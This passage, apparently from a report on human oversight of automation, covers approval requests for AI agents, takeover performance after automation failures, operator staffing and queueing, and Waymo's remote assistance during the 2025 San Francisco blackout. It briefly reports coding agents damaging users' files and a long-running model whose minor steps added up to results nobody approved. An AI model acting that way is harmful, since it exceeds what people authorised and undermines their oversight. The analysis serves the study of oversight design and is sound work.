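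The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked only roughly 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60 per cent when people reviewed everything and 55 per cent when the model did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases one at a time. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

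Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why people approved more of these actions when they had set rules, but it does show that asking people less often does not guarantee better answers. People in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action did far better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

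The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cannot show how often approval fails, since people seldom report uneventful sessions, but they support the recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a request should state whether the user can undo the action.

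Some agents also let users approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Users may examine plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. Approving plans also suits the way users and agents divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. But a sensible plan may still contain a harmful step, so irreversible steps need separate approval.

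Selective approval depends on correctly identifying which actions are consequential. Hsu and colleagues rank actions by how hard they are to reverse, from reading a record to moving money. Reversibility is an incomplete guide, because an agent can expose private data just by reading a file and passing it on. A series of minor steps can also add up to a result nobody would have approved, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

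For the pump, the hospital might require a doctor to fully review any large dose change and let the software make small changes by itself. The hospital would need the usual evidence for letting the software act alone, plus a limit on how much small changes can alter the dose in total before a doctor has to review it.

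## Taking over when the automation fails

When a system fails at a task, the operator has to do it by hand, which researchers call a return to manual. A doctor who has spent the day approving a pump's doses already knows the patients and has been making similar decisions, while a nurse who has watched the pump set doses by itself has made no such decisions. The out-of-the-loop problem is the slower or worse performance of operators who take over a task from automation.

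Endsley and Kiris tested for this problem in 1995. They gave students the same task with different levels of automation, and then the automation failed. Students who had used more automation generally did worse by hand and knew less about the situation, although their workload had been no lower. Endsley and Kiris suggested that a medium level of automation might be the best compromise.

One explanation is the generation effect, in which people remember a choice better if they made it themselves. If that is right, the nurse would be at a disadvantage even if she had watched the pump closely.

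### Eighteen experiments combined

Later experiments gave mixed results, so Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They were testing what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In this pattern, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*).

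The table shows each measure's average correlation with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

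The team could not average the sizes of the effects, because few of the experiments reported them. Instead, they ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. They then ranked the same systems by how well people performed with them, and treated two systems as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation, compares the two rankings pair by pair:

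τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on performance)

Suppose people recover equally well from failures of a low and a medium degree of automation, but worse from failures of a high degree. Of the three pairs of degrees, one is tied on recovery, and in the other two the higher degree goes with worse recovery, so τ = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

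Ranking made it possible to combine experiments that measured different things, but it discarded the size of each effect. Delays of one second and one minute both score −0.82 if they are statistically significant. An experiment too small to detect a real effect scores 0. In one experiment, 20 professional air traffic controllers tended to perform worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14), so the experiment scored 0 for return to manual.

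The averages for return to manual and situation awareness are also less certain than they look. The team tested only for effects in the direction they predicted. Tests for effects in either direction would have given *p* values of about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Endsley was an author of four of the nine return-to-manual experiments, so the nine are not fully independent.

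In the meta-analysis, performance after a failure tended to get worse as automation increased. No level gave the benefits without that drawback, so the results do not support a medium level as a general answer.

### From analysis to choosing an action

Failures seemed to harm performance most when automation began to help choose actions. Six of the experiments compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also recommended, chose or carried out actions. In these six, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control.

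The −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual, and they scored −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Even a score of −1 does not necessarily mean a large effect, since an experiment with two systems can score only −1, 0 or +1.

This boundary also differs from the one between the low- and high-automation modes. Software that recommends a dose for a doctor's approval is past this boundary but still in the low-automation mode. A hospital therefore cannot use the −0.90 to predict what would happen if it stopped requiring approval.

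*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that compared the two modes more directly, using a simulated robotic arm. People either steered the arm by hand along a line on the screen or used an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly during practice and for the first six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table.

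The autopilot gave the best results while it worked and the worst when it failed. The line alone also gave better results than steering by hand, and it did little harm when it was wrong. This supports keeping a person in control of the movement, at least in a task where following bad guidance causes a collision. The proximity warning failed on the same trial, so participants also lost a safeguard that might have alerted them.

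### The dispute over nuclear plant crews

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments included non-students, not all of whom were working in their own field. Of those four, only the experiment with the air traffic controllers measured return to manual.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed plant procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer assistance. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack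 effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They raised several objections, which differ in strength.

| Objection | How far it holds |
|---|---|
| The valve failed, not the computer aid | Partly: an aid that still works may help with a plant fault, but the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure from continuing |
| The experiment did not measure routine performance | It rules out a test of the whole trade-off, but not of performance after a failure |
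| Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference | Weaker since a later analysis with more data |
| The awareness measure was unsuitable | Strong |
| The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation | Worth some weight, though unfamiliar software could also explain the ratings |

To address the number of crews, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They put the statistical power of this analysis at 94 per cent. Power depends on the size of the effect being tested for, so the result is better evidence against a large harmful effect than against a small one.

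To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators after a scenario how important various plant readings had been, and compared the answers with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. That objection is persuasive, because an operator taking over needs to know the valve's position at that moment. Tao (2021) reports the opposite result for automated emergency procedures in nuclear plants, where high automation lowered workload but reduced situation awareness.

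Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure because they do not expect it. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so they may have expected it after the first scenario. But they did not always find the solution or use it again, so they had not simply learned a routine.

In laboratory tasks, mostly with students, automation fairly consistently makes people worse at taking over when it fails. There is very little evidence about professionals. The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to apply the laboratory correlations to a control room, but it does not establish that training and experience remove the problem. A hospital has to treat this as a plausible risk of unknown size.

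### Air traffic control with 204 students

A more recent experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), measured the delay in taking over, in seconds. In a simulator, 204 students looked for aircraft that were on course to pass too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by directing one aircraft to climb.

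Both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students using the more automated system took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, although they resolved about the same proportion of them. At 510 knots, a typical speed for an airliner, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time. The simulator required aircraft at the same height to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

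The result is clearer evidence of a delay than the meta-analysis provides, because each group had 102 people and faced the same failures. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the result does not establish that poorer awareness caused the delay. Students with the lower degree of automation also had to resolve the highlighted conflicts themselves, so they had much more practice at the action they needed when the automation failed.

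Students with the lower degree of automation, however, intervened more often when the aircraft were not in conflict. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students detected conflicts while the automation worked, so their experiment cannot test the full trade-off. Wickens and colleagues criticised the nuclear study for the same gap.

### Workload, fatigue and trust as warning signs

Griffiths and colleagues also looked for signs that a student was about to miss a failure. Every three minutes, the simulator paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each student's ratings before a failure with that student's average.

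| One-point rise above the student's own average | Change in the odds of resolving a missed conflict |
|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | 1.36 times higher |

If a student normally resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), a one-point rise in workload would reduce the success rate to about 70 per cent (odds of about 2.3 to 1). Engagement did not predict performance when the researchers combined the two groups.

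These results suggest that an adaptive system could use workload or fatigue ratings to reschedule work or change modes before a failure. But the ratings do not yet predict performance reliably enough for that, as the findings on trust show. In an earlier study, the same researchers tested 102 students with the same higher-degree system. Rising trust predicted a slower response, especially among students who already trusted the system more than others did. In the new experiment, trust did not predict performance with that system, and the benefit of higher trust appeared only with the lower-degree system.

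Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better understanding of what the automation will do. That would explain how trust could help despite the danger of complacency, but they did not measure whether students had learned to predict the system's errors. The other results also differed between the two studies. The earlier study found no effect of workload, but found that rising fatigue made students respond faster if their fatigue was generally low. Students in the later study reported more fatigue and a higher workload, which may explain some of the differences.

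### When a slower recovery is worth accepting

A higher cost after a failure does not by itself make low automation the better choice, because failures may be rare. If *f* is the share of cases in which the system fails, then

average cost per case = (1 − *f*) × routine cost + *f* × failure cost

Suppose a routine case costs 3 in the low-automation mode, mostly for the doctor's time, and 1 in the high-automation mode. A failure costs 200 in the low-automation mode and 1,000 in the high-automation mode, where staff take longer to recover.

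| Failure rate | Average cost, low automation | Average cost, high automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 400 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 200 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

High automation is cheaper only if the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 400 cases. An update or a change in patients could raise a learned system's failure rate above that level, and high automation would then no longer be cheaper, even if the staff handled failures as well as before.

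Recovery may also get worse as failures become rarer. If staff saw a failure only once in 1,000 cases, they might recover so slowly that each failure cost 2,500. High automation would then cost 3.5 per case, and low automation would again be cheaper. The hospital therefore has to estimate the cost of recovery at the failure rate it expects, and experiments with frequent failures cannot provide that estimate.

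### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has four steps, and an operator can lose time at each of them.

| Step | After low automation | After high automation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | A proposal prompts the doctor to check | Nothing may prompt the nurse unless an alarm sounds |
| Identify the mode | The system only proposes, so it has less to undo | The nurse has to find out what the system is still controlling |
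| Rebuild the picture | The doctor has seen the recent decisions | The nurse has to work back through readings and doses |
| Act | The doctor has been choosing doses | The nurse may not have handled a dose by hand for months |

Suppose a pump starts giving too much of a drug because its blood-pressure sensor has slipped, and the patient will be harmed in three minutes. A nurse takes 60 seconds to notice, 20 to see that the pump is still adjusting the dose, 90 to work out what the patient has received, and 30 to stop the pump and correct the dose. She finishes after 200 seconds, which is too late. An alarm that cut the first step to 5 seconds would bring the total to 145. If the patient would be harmed in two minutes instead, the hospital would also have to shorten another step.

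Of the steps in taking over, working out the current situation depends most on situation awareness. Experiments by Clark and colleagues (2017) and by Sethumadhavan (2009) linked better awareness to faster takeovers after an automation problem. How much work this step takes also depends on what the system has been doing. A nurse can read back through a list of doses, but someone who takes over from a software agent may first have to find out which files it changed and whether the changes depend on one another.

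The operator may not need to take back the whole task. Griffiths and colleagues note that in real work people may respond to a failure by giving up only some of the automated help. For example, a nurse might stop a drug pump from changing doses but let it keep delivering the last safe one while she calls a doctor. This gives her more time, if the pump has such a mode and she knows how to select it.

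### Mode errors in aircraft

A mode error happens when someone acts as if a system is in one mode while it is in another. A pilot who wrongly believes that the autopilot is holding the aircraft's height may not take over, because the pilot sees no need to.

In 2019, Gawron compiled a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In about ten of them, someone had selected the wrong mode or switched off the automation by accident. About 15 involved poor situation awareness or operators who were out of the loop, and some involved both kinds of problem. The list cannot show how often pilots make mode errors, but it shows that professional crews make them in real flights.

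Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the displays in such accidents did not give crews an accurate understanding of the automation. His examples differ in how the crew and the automation came to be at odds:

- On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the crew unintentionally switched off an automatic function.
- On Kenya Airways Flight 507, an automatic system that should have been on was never engaged.
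- On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the automation behaved in a way the crew did not expect after a sensor gave it wrong information.

Only the Turkish Airlines case involved faulty equipment, which is what people usually mean by a failure. In the other two cases, the automation was off. An alarm that sounds only when a component breaks might not sound in either of these, so an aircraft also needs a clear signal when a function the crew may be relying on is off.

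A single indicator of automation level would not solve this either. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group that found several airlines had defined fixed levels for their pilots and later abandoned them. Pilots could turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that did not form a simple scale. A pilot taking over therefore has to check each function, and the display should show which ones are active.

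### Takeovers in cars

Drivers have less time to take over than most operators, and usually less training. In a car at SAE Level 3, often called conditional automation, the driver can stop watching the road in certain conditions but has to take over when the car signals. Its designers therefore have to allow for a driver who is reading or looking at a phone.

At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels about 150 metres before regaining control, and one who needs ten travels about 300. The car therefore has to detect that the driver must take over while the hazard is still well ahead. In the Tempe crash, even an immediate warning would have left the operator only 5.6 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake or steer.

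How long a takeover takes depends on what counts as its end. A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Touching the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready to steer around a hazard. Designers should also measure how long drivers take to describe the traffic correctly and to steer as steadily as if they had been driving all along.

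An average takeover time would be a poor basis for a deadline, because half or more of drivers could be slower. If 95 per cent of drivers took over within eight seconds, up to 500 of every 10,000 takeovers would still take longer, and some of those might exceed a ten-second warning. The car therefore needs a way to stop safely if the driver does not respond.

Research on takeovers may not represent the failures drivers will meet. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 driving studies and concluded that many used similar scenarios, covering only a few types of failure. A driver who responds well to a clear request to take over may do much worse when the car misreads the road and gives no warning.

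Training could help drivers understand these limits. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws on aviation to argue for minimum training standards for partly automated cars. Pilots needed to know more about how their automation worked than people had expected, and the automation sometimes distracted them. The comparison supports teaching drivers about the automation's modes and limits, but drivers may gain less from the same training because pilots train regularly and usually fly with a colleague.

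### Whether transparent displays help

If poor situation awareness slows recovery, a display that keeps operators informed might speed it up without giving up the benefits of high automation. Researchers call a display transparent when it shows what the system is doing and why, or the data it is using. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

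Wickens describes more encouraging results from 48 people with air traffic control experience, who used software that recommended how to prevent conflicts between aircraft. After a period of giving only correct advice, the software recommended sending one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, including heights and climbs that were hard to judge on the normal radar screen.

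Performance fell sharply at this first failure among participants without the side view, but much less among those who had it. Participants with the side view also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The side view let them check the advice against evidence.

This is good evidence that the right information can help people catch bad advice. It is weaker evidence about taking over from high automation, because participants could accept or reject each recommendation and were therefore in the low-automation mode throughout. The experiment also did not test a failure of less advanced automation, so it cannot show that the display removed the additional harm done when more advanced automation fails. Wickens says the full experiment has yet to be done.

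Displays that explain a system's reasoning have a less consistent record. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of a leading model for such displays. The model, developed by US military researchers, calls for showing a system's goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes.

| Predicted benefit | What the tests found |
|---|---|
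| Better performance | Sometimes, but not always as the amount of information increased |
| Better situation awareness | Small improvements in one experiment and none in another |
| Better-judged trust | Convincing in some tests, limited to certain parts of the data in others |
| Lower or unchanged workload | Mostly no significant effect |

The tests used different tasks, and researchers interpreted the model differently when they built their displays. The mixed results could therefore mean that transparency often fails to help, or that some of the displays were poor. Either way, a hospital should not assume that adding an explanation to a pump will speed up recovery from a failure. A nurse may also have no time to read the explanation in an emergency.

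Skraaning and colleagues note that some fields use "transparent" in the opposite sense, to describe technology so unobtrusive that users do not notice it. They use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The manufacturer intended an automatic flight-control function called MCAS to work without the pilots having to attend to it. In two fatal accidents, MCAS acted on wrong sensor data. Hiding a function can save operators attention while it works, but they may be unable to identify it when it fails. A function that can endanger people should therefore be visible whenever it acts, and the operator should know how to turn it off.

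When a nurse takes over the pump, the most useful display is probably a short one that shows the current mode first, then the last few doses, the patient's readings and any sensor that looks faulty. A link to the software's full reasoning can wait until the patient is safe. The hospital can test this display in a simulator by making the pump fail without warning and timing how long nurses take to restore a safe dose.

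Such a test needs many nurses, because each can be surprised only once. The hospital would need about 75 nurses with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large, relative to the variation between people, as the delay in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment. Several hospitals that use the same pump could run the test together. Later failures would still be useful practice for the same nurses, but the hospital should analyse them separately from the first.

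## How many operators are needed and where their attention goes

A nurse can take over a failing pump only if she is free when it fails. If she looks after ten pumps and two fail together, the second patient has to wait, however good her display is. How many systems one person can look after depends largely on how automated the systems are, because a system that handles more by itself needs attention less often.

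### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system runs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. Fan-out is the number of systems that one operator can control effectively. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) discusses an upper limit that earlier researchers proposed for identical robots working independently:

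fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a hospital supervises its pumps from a central room, and each pump runs for 20 minutes before an operator has to spend 2 minutes on it. While one pump runs, the operator can attend to ten others, so the limit is 11. But an operator with 11 pumps is busy for her whole shift, and cannot take a break or deal with a pump that needs longer than usual. If the hospital wants her to be busy at most 70 per cent of the time, it can give her 7 pumps (0.7 × 11 = 7.7).

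Lowering the pumps' level of autonomy changes these numbers sharply. If an operator had to approve every dose change, a pump might need 2 minutes of attention after every 4 minutes of running. One operator could then handle at most 3 pumps, or 2 if the operator should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time.

Neglect time is partly the hospital's choice. A pump may be able to deliver doses for eight hours without needing attention, but its neglect time is 20 minutes if the hospital will not leave it unchecked for longer. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore base their equation on activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, whether or not people are willing to leave it alone for that long.

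Interaction time must include the time an operator spends working out what has happened, which took the nurse 90 seconds in the earlier takeover example. Better displays, like better software, can therefore raise fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) consider autonomy and interface design together for this reason in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Halving interaction time to 1 minute would raise the limit from 11 pumps to 21, as would doubling neglect time.

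### When learning removes the easy problems

Retraining may double neglect time, but the problems that remain may take longer to solve.

| Situation | NT | IT | Limit | Pumps at 70% busy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 min | 2 min | 11 | 7 |
| Half as many problems, equally hard | 40 min | 2 min | 21 | 14 |
| Only the quick problems disappear | 40 min | 3 min | 14 | 10 |
| Half as many problems, each taking twice as long | 40 min | 4 min | 11 | 7 |

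In the third row, half of the original problems took 1 minute each and half took 3, and retraining removed the 1-minute ones. In the last row, the operator gets half as many calls but can't look after any more pumps than before.

The mix of problems can change, as it did for one self-driving car company. In early 2026 seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about the staff who help their vehicles remotely (letters beginning with Aurora, 2026). One of them, Motional, wrote that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6 per cent after its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional did not report how long requests took before or after the change, so it is unclear whether each agent could support more cars. An organisation should measure both times again after each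 update.

### Queues

The fan-out formula assumes that pumps need help one after another. Real requests arrive irregularly, with several in one minute and then none for ten. The table shows what happens if each pump needs help at random times and the length of each interaction varies as standard queueing models assume. Pumps still run for an average of 20 minutes before needing help, and interactions still last an average of 2 minutes.

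| Pumps per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 0.6 minutes |
| 7 | 59% | 1.7 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 pumps, patients wait on average more than twice as long as the help takes, yet the operator is idle for 16 per cent of her shift. A manager who looked only at how busy she was might think she could take on more pumps.

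Pooling operators shortens the wait. If ten operators with 7 pumps each become one team that answers calls from all 70, the average wait falls from 1.7 minutes to about 3 seconds. Without pooling, a patient could wait for one operator while another was idle.

However, a pooled operator may not know the patient. If she needs 3 minutes instead of 2 to understand and solve the problem, the average wait rises to about 48 seconds. Counting the wait and the help, a problem then lasts about 3.8 minutes, slightly longer than the 3.7 minutes before pooling. Pooling works best for questions that anyone can answer from the screen.

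Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a pool of agents for such questions. According to its letter to Senator Markey, the software passes each request to an agent trained for that kind of task, who typically spends only seconds on it and then returns to the pool.

### The San Francisco blackout

Pooling operators helps little when one cause makes many systems need attention at once. If a faulty update affects all 70 pumps, ten operators need seven rounds of 2 minutes each, so the last ten patients wait 12 minutes before anyone starts to help them. If the fault harms patients within 3 minutes, the team can help only the first ten in time.

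On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and cars stood in the road waiting. Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

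Accounts of the scale differ. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The second account is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across six cities two months later.

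The consequences extended to emergency services. SFCTA reports that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The surge had therefore overwhelmed both the staff who help the cars and those who answer the phone. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds.

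Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, cars programmed with the same caution sent more simultaneous requests than the staff could answer.

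Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect raises their autonomy in those conditions. If all 7,000 crossings were independent and free of errors, the 3/*n* rule would support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. But a person had confirmed some of them, so they are weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

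### Which request comes first

When requests outnumber operators, answering them in order of arrival can be dangerous. Suppose one hospital patient can safely wait half an hour, and a second, who calls a moment later, will come to harm in 3 minutes. If each request takes 2 minutes, the operator has to help the second patient first. The hospital should rank requests by how soon harm will occur and how serious it would be.

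The order in which staff should help systems may also depend on how those systems affect one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A ranking that scores each car separately would not account for this. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since introduced a way to prioritise operational problems.

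A different question is which robots people should help if their help also teaches the robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, addressed this for a fleet in which all the robots run the same learned model and a few people can control them remotely. At each moment, the software follows these steps:

1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. It keeps each person with their current robot for a minimum time, and for longer if that robot still has high priority.
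3. It sends anyone who is free to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
4. It leaves robots with a score of zero alone, even if a person is available.

The actions people take while controlling a robot become training data for the whole fleet. The best scoring rule tested gives priority to stuck robots, then to those whose model is uncertain, and then to those likely to get stuck. Early on, however, it leaves stuck robots alone, because people improve the model more by demonstrating the task than by resetting robots that will soon fail again.

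Hoque and colleagues judged each rule by its return on human effort:

return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The main tests simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and handling a cube with a robotic hand. In all three, robots completed more tasks under the new rule than under the alternatives, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher. The new rule's advantage was smaller in the cube task, where robots also needed more resets than under some other rules.

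The supervisors in these simulations were programs that already knew how to do the tasks. In a test with two people and four real robot arms pushing blocks, the new rule did only slightly better. One likely reason is that people could choose any of several equally good pushes, so the model was uncertain which one to copy even though the robot didn't need help.

The simulations also assume that all supervisors are equally skilled, know the full situation and can switch between robots instantly. The takeover experiments give good reason to doubt that supervisors know the full situation or can switch instantly. Later work on assigning predictions within workload limits relaxes the assumption of equal skill by learning who is good at which cases, but it does not deal with robots that are stuck. *Fleet-DAgger* therefore helps show that the order in which robots get help can affect learning, but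 it is much less useful for deciding how many people to employ.

### Staffing in 2026

Waymo has published the most about its staffing. Its *Advice not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, but some vehicles are parked or charging at any moment.

Distance driven gives a better idea of the workload. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Over the same week, 70 posts staffed around the clock provide 11,760 hours of duty, so there are about 340 miles of driving for each hour of duty. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, each agent on duty supports about 17 moving cars.

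KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's figure counts only those on duty. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four 40-hour jobs. Waymo therefore probably needs nearly 300 operators, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A hospital that compared its payroll with the 70 would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

The table summarises the letters from all seven companies. In remote advice, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle decides whether to follow it. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's movement.

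| Company | What remote staff may do | Staffing information in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise, and in rare cases prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph | About 70 on duty, half in the US and half in the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto |
| Zoox | Advise | More than one US centre |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, with 12-hour shifts |
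| May Mobility | Advise | A "relatively small number" in Michigan |
| Motional | Advise | One centre in Las Vegas |
| Nuro | Advise | Centres in the US |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph function outside training. Tesla's staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less.

Whether operators drive the cars or only advise them affects staffing. A car under remote control has no neglect time, and setting NT = 0 in the formula gives a limit of one car per operator while the operator is driving. An operator who only advises can answer another car seconds later.

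Remote driving also depends more on a fast connection than remote advice does. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard limits the delay for remote advice.

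An agent's advice can still cause harm, even though all seven companies say their vehicles reject unsafe suggestions. The senator's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo therefore still needs to give agents enough time to look properly, even if the car can refuse their advice.

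Tesla told California's regulator that its robotaxi service relies on both in-car drivers and remote operators, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. For those cars, remote operators add to the number of staff instead of replacing drivers.

Ratios of vehicles to operators for robotaxis do not transfer to drones, because a car can often wait at the side of the road while a hovering drone uses up its battery. Drone operators may also need longer in an emergency. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings described a limited experiment with an army drone. Supervising the automation helped in normal conditions. It could slow the response when uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident, though it did no worse than manual control. A company that measured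 interaction time only on routine flights could therefore give each operator too many drones.

### What the companies do not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information, although its published totals allow a rough estimate. It did not tell San Francisco officials how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff it had hired for surges. At an earlier meeting with the state regulator, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

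Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to measuring autonomy by the number of requests, but a regulator checking staffing needs different figures, such as the longest waits, the share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds and the largest number of cars waiting at once. Those would show whether there are enough agents without revealing much about how the software works. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that, after the blackout, Cummings called for regulation of how companies use remote operation.

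Waymo also says that its cars make fewer requests per mile as they improve, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. A falling average would justify fewer staff on an ordinary day, but not on a day like 20 December, when the staff needed depended on how many cars sent requests at the same time.

### Spending the time that automation saves

If retraining doubles the pumps' neglect time without lengthening interaction time, each operator can look after 14 pumps instead of 7. The hospital can use the freed operator time in several ways.

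| Use of the saving | Pumps | Operators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff | 70 | 5 | Lower wage costs |
| More volume | 140 | 10 | More patients, but twice as many calls if a shared fault occurs |
| Better checking | 70 | 10 | Half of the team's time is free for other work |

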